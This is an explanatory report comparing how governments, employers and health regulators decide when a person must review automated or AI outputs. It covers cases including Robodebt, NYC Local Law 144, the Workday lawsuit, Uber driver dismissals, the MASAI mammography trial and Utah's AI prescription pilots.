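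Immigration lawyers quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* doubt that officers review applications closely enough. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application, and argues that a high-risk flag leads them to look for reasons to refuse. Yameena Ansari says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted them. IRCC replied that its tools work under human oversight and do not make or alter decisions, though its website describes some of them as "making some decisions" in routine cases.

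Two minutes would be very little time to weigh a disputed file. But lawyers mostly see refusals, so their experience can't show how officers treat flagged files overall. A better test would give officers the same files with and without the triage result. IRCC does check for mistaken approvals. According to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), officers fully review a percentage of the applications that its visitor visa tool selects for approval.

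Applicants can learn little about their own cases from what the government publishes. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the visitor visa assessment with Reddit discussions in which applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. The published safeguards told these applicants little about their own cases, though people who post about their visas may be unusually worried or unlucky. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 systems in the federal AI register and found that the entries contain little information about the discretion of the people who use the systems.

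### The US test for high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses a definition instead of a score. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, classifies AI as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. The memorandum also lists uses it presumes are high-impact, such as ruling on requests for federal benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

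AI can be high-impact whether or not an official oversees the decision. It is harder to determine when an output is a *principal* basis for that decision. If a benefits officer reads a fraud score, a medical report and the claimant's statement, the agency could argue that the score was not a principal basis because the officer also considered the other two. Colorado's Act would cover such a score more easily, because the score would only need to materially influence the decision.

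Once AI is high-impact, the agency must test it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who use it. The agency must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. It must give people harmed by an AI-enabled decision access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". These rules don't require an official to make each decision. OMB's 2024 memorandum also required agencies to let people opt out of AI in favor of a human alternative where practicable, but the 2025 version dropped that requirement.

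An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system by finding in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency has to report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The first ground makes sense where waiting for a person would be dangerous. The second is about the agency's workload, and an agency with a large backlog could use it to drop review when its staff are most likely to rush.

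The memorandum gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place and required them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. It does not cover national security systems.

### The duty to inquire in English law

English public law has no list of decisions that an official must make in person. Courts look at how the official reached the decision. The leading case, reported in 1977, arose after the education secretary ordered the council in Tameside to go ahead with a plan to end selection in its schools. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock said the court had to decide whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

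The same duty applies to an official who adopts an AI recommendation. Suppose a council's software recommends refusing a disabled parking permit on the ground that the applicant can walk too far to qualify, but a doctor's letter in the file contradicts this. An officer who signs the refusal without reading the letter has probably not taken reasonable steps. If nothing in the file conflicts with the recommendation and the council has tested the software well, the officer may be able to accept it quickly. Courts usually step in only if no reasonable official could have thought the information was enough.

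Human review does not always satisfy a public body's legal duties. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty in using facial recognition, even though officers had to confirm a match before acting on it. The force had breached the duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the supplier's confidentiality about the system as an excuse. The equality duty is separate from the Tameside duty, but together they suggest that a public body may have to examine the tool as well as the individual case.

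Parliament can let a computer make decisions in place of an official. The Social Security Act 1998 allows this for benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. The safeguards in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR can then apply, but a court may have no officer's inquiries into the case to examine.

### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's traditional test is whether a decision involves discretion. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, a government advisory body, advised that software should generally make only decisions that involve none, and should otherwise just assist an official. Australian social security law goes further by letting the department use computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the department's own.

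The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, exposed a problem with this approach. The government compared the fortnightly earnings that benefit recipients had reported with the annual income in their tax records. Where the figures did not match, it could spread the annual income evenly across the year and demand repayment. A person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging would give an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those without work, so the person would appear to have been overpaid even if they had reported their earnings honestly.

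Before Robodebt, staff did more to check such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone had no legal basis. By the time a judge approved a settlement in 2021, the government had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people.

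A rule that reserves discretionary decisions for officials might not have prevented these unlawful debts, because averaging looks like simple arithmetic. But treating an average as proof of what someone earned in a given fortnight is a judgment. Canada's directive could miss the same kind of error because it excludes systems that automate calculations, although it does cover data matching that informs an officer's decision. Having a person involved would not have been enough by itself, since staff applied averaging by hand in the scheme's early phase and those debts were just as unlawful.

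In July 2023, a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with independent scrutiny of the rules that systems follow and a clear way for people to seek review. The government accepted this and began consulting on a framework in late 2024. From December 10, 2026, a narrower change will require organizations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer or with substantial help from one. This should make another scheme like Robodebt easier to notice, but it doesn't give people a right to human review.

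### Autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use, and the department must test them and train operators. A commander may exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon, and the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It does not define "appropriate", so the amount of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation. Some defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, including human-supervised systems that protect ships or bases from attacks too fast for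 a person to answer one by one. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

### What each scheme measures

| Scheme | Effect on the person | Reversibility | Role of the output | Type of legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Part of the score | Part of the score | Part of the score; assistance is enough to be covered | Administrative decisions that take judgment |
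| IRCC's practice | Officers make all refusals | Not a separate test | Tools approve eligibility and, in two programs, whole applications | Officers usually keep admissibility |
| M-25-21 | Must be significant | Not in the definition | Must be a principal basis | Not a test |
| Tameside duty | Can affect how much inquiry is reasonable | Can affect how much inquiry is reasonable | The official must still take reasonable steps | The statute sets the question to answer |
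| Australia's 2004 advice | Not the main test | Not the main test | Deciding is treated differently from assisting | Discretionary powers stay with officials |
| Directive 3000.09 | Use of force | Not a separate test | The weapon selects and engages targets | Military command |

The rules differ when software recommends ending a disability benefit and an official signs the letter. Canada requires the official's signature only if the system scores at Level III or above. Under M-25-21, the claimant should be able to appeal if the recommendation was a principal basis for the decision, even though an official signed. An English court could ask what the official read before signing. Australia's 2004 advice would depend on whether the law gave the official any discretion to continue the payments.

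Reversibility gets surprisingly little weight. Only Canada scores it, and the work permit tools received one point for a reversible decision out of a total of 52. Yet reversibility makes a large difference to when an official needs to review a decision. If a claimant can receive missed payments within a week, review on appeal may be enough. But if the claimant would lose their home while waiting for the appeal, an official needs to catch the mistake before the payments stop.

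## How do employers decide which staffing decisions a person must review?

Employers usually automate the early stages of hiring and leave the later ones to people. Most rejections happen in the early stages, so most rejected applicants get the least human attention. Practice varies more after hiring. Ride-hailing platforms let software set pay and assign work, while courts and lawmakers increasingly want a person to decide on dismissal.

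### Advertising and sourcing

Software affects who gets a job before anyone applies. Advertising platforms choose which users see a vacancy, and recruiting tools search old applications for people worth contacting. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's personnel software, which has a feature called Fetch that shows recruiters promising past applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Recruiters can consider the people Fetch finds but have no reason to look at those it leaves out, who never learn that it passed them over.

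In a 2019 experiment, Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook, gave them the same target audience and measured who saw them. In the most skewed cases, the audience was 90% male for ads for lumber jobs and 85% female for ads for supermarket cashiers. Human review of individual cases can't fix this skew, because nobody has made a decision about an individual that a reviewer could reopen. Instead, an employer would have to compare the people who saw the ad with the people who could do the job.

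The EU's AI Act lists targeted job advertising as a high-risk use, while Colorado's Act leaves advertising out. New York City's hiring law also leaves out outreach tools that don't score candidates, according to STMicro's *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

### Screening, interviews and selection

The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers, which used automated tools mainly for jobs with many applicants and for graduate or early-career roles, where CVs contain little information. The tools scored CVs, written answers, behavior games, psychometric tests and interview transcripts. Some also assessed the tone and language of video interviews to predict personality. The ICO saw no employer using emotion detection.

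Most of these employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went forward. The ICO disagreed because it frequently saw signs that managers neglected low-scoring candidates, as in its red-amber-green case study, and employers could not consistently show how they guarded against this.

The examples in the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* cover most of a hiring round:

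| Candidate | What happens | How the ICO classes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks an essential requirement | Software rejects the candidate after a yes-or-no answer | Not a decision, only a fixed rule |
| Scores below the pass mark | Software sends a rejection email | Solely automated |
| Passes, but ranks too low for an interview | A manager rejects the candidate without considering every application | Solely automated |
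| Gets an interview | A manager decides after meeting the candidate | Not solely automated |

Employers are most likely to misjudge the third case. These candidates passed the test, but a manager filled the interview slots from the top of the ranking and rejected the rest without considering all of them.

Early rejections also far outnumber late ones. The company in the ICO's example has 10,000 applicants for 100 roles. If it interviews 300 of them, managers meet only 200 of the 9,900 people it rejects. The other 9,700 (98%) are rejected before any interview. If only 1% of those early rejections are mistakes, 97 people are wrongly rejected.

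It can still be reasonable to put reviewers at the end of the hiring process, because a mistake at the interview stage usually harms the candidate more. An average applicant to this company has a 1% chance of a job, while an interviewee has a one in three chance. But a strong applicant whose answers the tool misreads may lose much more than a 1% chance. The case for late review is also weaker if many employers use the same tool, since one candidate could then lose many jobs to the same error.

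Survey evidence on rejections is limited. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals automated rejections entirely. That figure may include rejections based on yes-or-no questions, which the ICO does not count. It probably leaves out employers whose managers click "reject" without reading.

The ICO now expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in every decision about every candidate, at each stage, or to let software decide and provide the safeguards that UK law requires. It also wants suppliers to review how they design and market their tools. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, employers should test for bias regularly and review it monthly. Only a few of the employers the ICO spoke to reviewed outcomes for bias regularly.

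The second option will probably be cheaper for a large employer. The ICO found that many already had procedures for candidates to contest recruitment decisions and have a person step in, so they would mainly need to tell candidates about the automation and make those procedures easy to use. The ICO's report may therefore lead to more appeals without managers reading many more applications. Monthly bias reviews could do more for people who never appeal, because they can show that a tool is rejecting one group too often.

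Employers in the EU may face closer checks in 2027. The EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment as the subject of that year's joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law does not give candidates a right to human review. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as giving applicants the right to request alternative methods, but the city's final rules do not require employers to provide them.

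What people do still matters, because it determines whether the law applies at all. A tool is covered only if its score, ranking or recommendation substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. The city's rules limit this to three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including human judgment.

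New York's law applies if an employer gives an AI score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and experience and a work sample 30% each. It does not apply if the employer weights all three equally, even though the tool and any bias in it are the same. Colorado's new rules would presume that the score influenced the decision in both cases. The New York threshold is also hard to check from outside, because a hurried manager may rely on the score much more than the official weights suggest.

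Few employers appear to publish the required documents. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. A missing report is hard to interpret because the employer may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its managers keep enough discretion for the law not to apply.

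In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had found one potential breach among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 in the same group, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

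Neither the study nor the audit figures show how many employers used the threshold to avoid the law. An employer that decides its managers keep enough discretion does not have to report that decision or publish its reasons. More inspections would help only if inspectors could see how managers use the scores. Colorado deals with this better by putting the burden of proof on the employer.

### The Workday case

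Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, says that more than 100 employers using Workday's software rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent* that the main US laws against employment discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and that Mobley's lawyers argue Workday is such an agent.

Judge Rita Lin let this argument go forward in 2024, finding it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to the company their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling depended heavily on how much of this work the software did and how much authority it had, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended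 it. They cover race, sex, age and disability, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*.

Workday has kept trying to end or narrow the case, arguing in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, as HR Dive reported. Fellows (2026) reports in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that Judge Lin largely denied the company's latest motion to dismiss in mid-2026. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a group action, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. The plaintiffs also want to represent much larger groups of applicants.

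On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse that request and to break up the existing age group. Its defense relies partly on human review, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

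If the court accepts this, a supplier's liability will depend partly on how its customers' recruiters work. It is harder to argue that an employer delegated its screening if a recruiter reads every application than if the recruiter clicks through a ranked list. The EU's top court reached a similar position on credit scores in the SCHUFA case. The employer's own liability depends less on how recruiters work, because US law lets applicants challenge a screening method with a discriminatory effect even if a person made the final choice.

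Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI features, which employers can switch on or off, scored most of the people who joined the age claim. In their declarations, the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This supports Workday's point that many of the rejections had nothing to do with its AI, but it does little to show that the AI was fair, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A proper test would compare rejection rates by age with the features on and off. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data did not include it.

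Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether Workday was an agent or whether its tools discriminated.

### Pay, shifts and discipline

Many employers also use software to manage workers after hiring them. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, published in 2025, found that 90% of US firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries surveyed and 40% in Japan. These figures include fairly simple tools, and they include firms regardless of whether a manager checks the results.

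In a 2025 survey of 1,342 US managers by Resume Builder, a careers website, six in ten said they used AI for decisions about the people they managed. Of those, 78% used it for raises and 64% for dismissals, and more than a fifth frequently let it decide without human input. The survey is weak evidence, because a manager who asks a chatbot how to word a dismissal letter could be counted with one who asks it whom to dismiss. But it suggests that some managers use AI on their own initiative, in which case the only reviewer is the manager who asked for the advice.

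On ride-hailing platforms, software sets pay and assigns work directly. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023 treated ride assignment, price calculation and driver ratings as automated decisions, so drivers were entitled to an explanation of the logic behind them. A Dutch foundation has since argued in a collective claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, that automated pay and ride assignment break the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions.

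A person can't practically approve each ride offer, because it has to reach a driver within seconds. Staff could more easily check pay patterns across drivers and review individual complaints. Disciplinary decisions are slower and less frequent, so a person can realistically review each one. California now requires human oversight of discipline and dismissal, according to Employment Law Solicitors' *AI Disciplinary Decisions* (2026).

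### Dismissal at Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam court issued three rulings on April 4, 2023, two about Uber and one about its competitor Ola. One of the Uber cases concerned four drivers whose accounts the company had permanently closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that people had made these decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process:

1. Software checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules and flagged possible fraud.
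2. Two members of Uber's risk team decided whether to close the account.
3. Internal protocols required them to analyze facts beyond the software's findings before confirming fraud or ruling it out.

The court found that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber's team was in Kraków, and the company did not show that its investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of one of the drivers' barristers, reported that the appeal court overturned a lower court's finding that had accepted Uber's account of its reviewers.

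The court reached the opposite result for the fourth driver. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court therefore found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

Uber's process was stricter on paper than the hiring reviews that the ICO describes, since it had two reviewers and written instructions to look beyond the software. But Uber couldn't show what the reviewers had done in these cases. An employer in the same position would need records of what each reviewer examined and why they agreed with the software. Interviewing the worker is better still, because the worker may have an innocent explanation that isn't in the software's data. An interview is not conclusive, though, since the company could ignore the answers.

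According to WageIndicator, drivers in the Ola case asked for information about their fraud probability scores, their "earning profiles" and the allocation of rides. The dispute was about access to information, so the court did not examine a team of reviewers in the same way. But it counted calculating a fraud score as an automated decision. This matters for dismissals because a platform may owe drivers an explanation of the score even if a person later decides whether to close the account.

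In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over a separate complaint from French drivers. The authority found that no human intervened when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The case covers 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

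Uber says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out temporary suspensions, which were a large part of the case. But the authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so its size is a poor measure of how much the drivers lost.

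### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

The rule covers temporary suspensions, which Uber had automated. This protects drivers from suddenly losing their income because of a software error, but a platform then needs staff available at all hours to suspend a driver who may be dangerous. Workers can also ask the platform to review some other automated decisions, including a refusal to pay for work, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.

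The directive requires platforms to give the people who oversee these systems the training and authority to override them, and prohibits platforms from punishing overseers who do so. It does not specify how long a reviewer should spend on a suspension or what evidence they should read. The Amsterdam court's reasoning about symbolic review will therefore remain useful when a worker claims that the person who closed an account only confirmed the software's recommendation.

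These protections apply to self-employed workers as well as employees. That matters in the Netherlands, where the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that Uber drivers were independent contractors (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026, *The EU Platform Work Directive*).

EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company such as Uber. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the GDPR continues to apply. Until the country passes its own law, a driver whose account software closed will mostly have to argue, as the Uber drivers did, that no person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

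## Where must a clinician review what medical AI produces?

In clinical care, whether a clinician must review an AI output depends mainly on what the system does and how well its maker has tested it. Regulators have let a few systems report results without a clinician's review. In US health insurance, software can usually approve a treatment, but a clinician has to be the one who decides to refuse it.

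### The FDA's test for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that advise clinicians, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. A program has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from lab tests or sensors, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
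2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians use in discussing a patient, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A program that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays can therefore avoid device regulation. If it also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it is a device. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and by having the software flag missing or unexpected patient data.

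The fourth condition also excludes software for urgent decisions. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may qualify, but one that predicts it for the next 24 hours does not. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. This is a risk criterion because it depends on whether review would work. The agency still has not defined "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out, so the developer of a hospital warning system may not know whether its software qualifies.

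Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device. In its 2026 guidance, the agency says it will not enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers then don't have to add poor options just to make a list, but a clinician who sees one answer has less to compare it with.

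None of this requires a doctor to review anything. The FDA regulates products rather than medical practice, and it decides whether software is a device by what the developer intends it to do. A doctor who accepts every suggestion unread therefore doesn't turn the software into a device, whereas in the SCHUFA case it mattered how closely customers followed the output.

### Systems that report on their own

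A developer of software that counts as a medical device can ask the FDA to authorize it for use without a clinician's interpretation. The FDA first authorized such software in 2018. It was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, without a specialist looking at the photographs first.

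Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites and compared its results with those of a specialist reading center that had more detailed images. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease. The system found 173 of them (87%) and missed 25. It also wrongly referred 65 of the other 621.

A system that misses 13% of cases may still be worth using without a reviewer, because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye exam and the alternative is often no exam at all. In a later trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues with 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the automated exam at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. If a specialist had to check every photograph, the clinic would lose much of that advantage.

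In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which can issue a final report on a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99%), while radiologists had identified 72% in their original reports. That comparison probably favors the software, since a radiologist may deliberately leave out an old or harmless finding.

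ChestLink would have reported 130 of these X-rays as normal on its own, and 10 of those reports, or about one in 13, would have been wrong, including one that missed a critical abnormality. The error rate is high partly because most of these patients were ill, and it would be lower in a healthier group. The savings would also have been modest, because those 130 reports covered under 9% of the X-rays.

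Certification lets Oxipit sell the product, but a hospital may still need a radiologist. EU radiation safety law makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each X-ray, including evaluating the result. A hospital therefore has to check its national rules before it lets software sign a report.

Both systems act alone only when the result is reassuring, much as Canada's immigration tools can approve applicants but not refuse them. Medical errors are harder to notice than a wrongful visa refusal, which the applicant knows about and can object to. A patient who receives a wrong "normal" result has no reason to ask for a second opinion, so review on appeal offers almost no protection. Evidence that the systems are reliable has to come from testing before use and from checks on a sample of normal results afterward.

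### The MASAI mammography trial

The best test of a review trigger in medicine comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). They then counted interval cancers, defined as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*).

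| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. The number of cancers that appeared later is therefore important. If single reading had missed dangerous tumors, more of them should have appeared over the next two years, but they did not.

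The ecancer press release *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the evidence when it credits the AI with a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer of these interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference could be chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly passed that test.

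The trial has other limits. It changed two things at once, so the marks on the scans may explain more of the extra cancers detected than the rule for assigning one or two readers. It also tested only one product in one country's screening program. A radiologist read every scan in both groups, so the trial offers no direct evidence for leaving scans to AI alone. AJMC (2026) quotes a Lancet news release in which lead author Jessie Gommers said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

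Even so, MASAI shows what happens to the cases that get less review, a question most organizations never ask about their triggers. A benefits agency could run a similar trial by randomly assigning low-risk claims to one reviewer or two and counting the errors found later.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone further than most places by letting AI renew prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test a product. The first medical pilot, with the company Doctronic, became public in January 2026. A patient photographs an old pill bottle or label, and the system checks the prescription against a national database. The patient also answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The system then either recommends a renewal or sends the case to a physician.

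The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI cannot renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The company also left out all injectable drugs. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot excludes higher-risk drugs and those that need regular lab monitoring, but the list attached to the contract includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding, and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, for which doctors normally order periodic blood tests. The system is supposed to ask whether patients have had the tests they need.

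Physician review becomes lighter as the pilot proceeds. Utah has since approved similar arrangements for Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health, which prescribes acne creams:

| Pilot | Physician reviews before the prescription goes out | Physician reviews afterward | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
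| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | A sample each week |

These numbers are small for a safety test. If physicians find no dangerous renewal among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases. After 1,250 patients without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.24%. The first phase also averages little more than one patient for each drug on Doctronic's list. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Reviewing that many in each of the list's nine classes would be a much better test, but the contract requires only 250 patients in total.

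The contract does not require Doctronic to carry malpractice insurance, but the company says it has a policy that covers its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state agencies involved. The state also agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals.

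In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused a day later, and officials pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a fair answer about the first phase, but the board was worried about the later ones, when the AI would act first.

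Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Doctronic also gives a more generous figure of 97%, which counts every case in which at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate, even if the first had doubts. Physicians called the AI's decision overly cautious in 31% of the cases it did not approve.

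Doctronic's contract lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. For Legion's pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement in the first phase and more than 99% in the second. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet that standard, although the two companies may not measure agreement in the same way. Disagreement doesn't show that the AI was wrong. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah presented to the medical board, indicates that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with one another, and that most disputed cases carried only mild risk.

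Since the launch, the state has started an independent evaluation, removed one drug from the list and strengthened the requirements on access to patients' health records. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found ways a malicious user might exploit the system. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had produced no evidence about renewals that go out before a physician sees them.

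The Nolla pilot, which Utah added in the autumn, carries more risk because the AI issues first prescriptions instead of renewing a doctor's. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it does not handle severe acne or oral drugs. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use.

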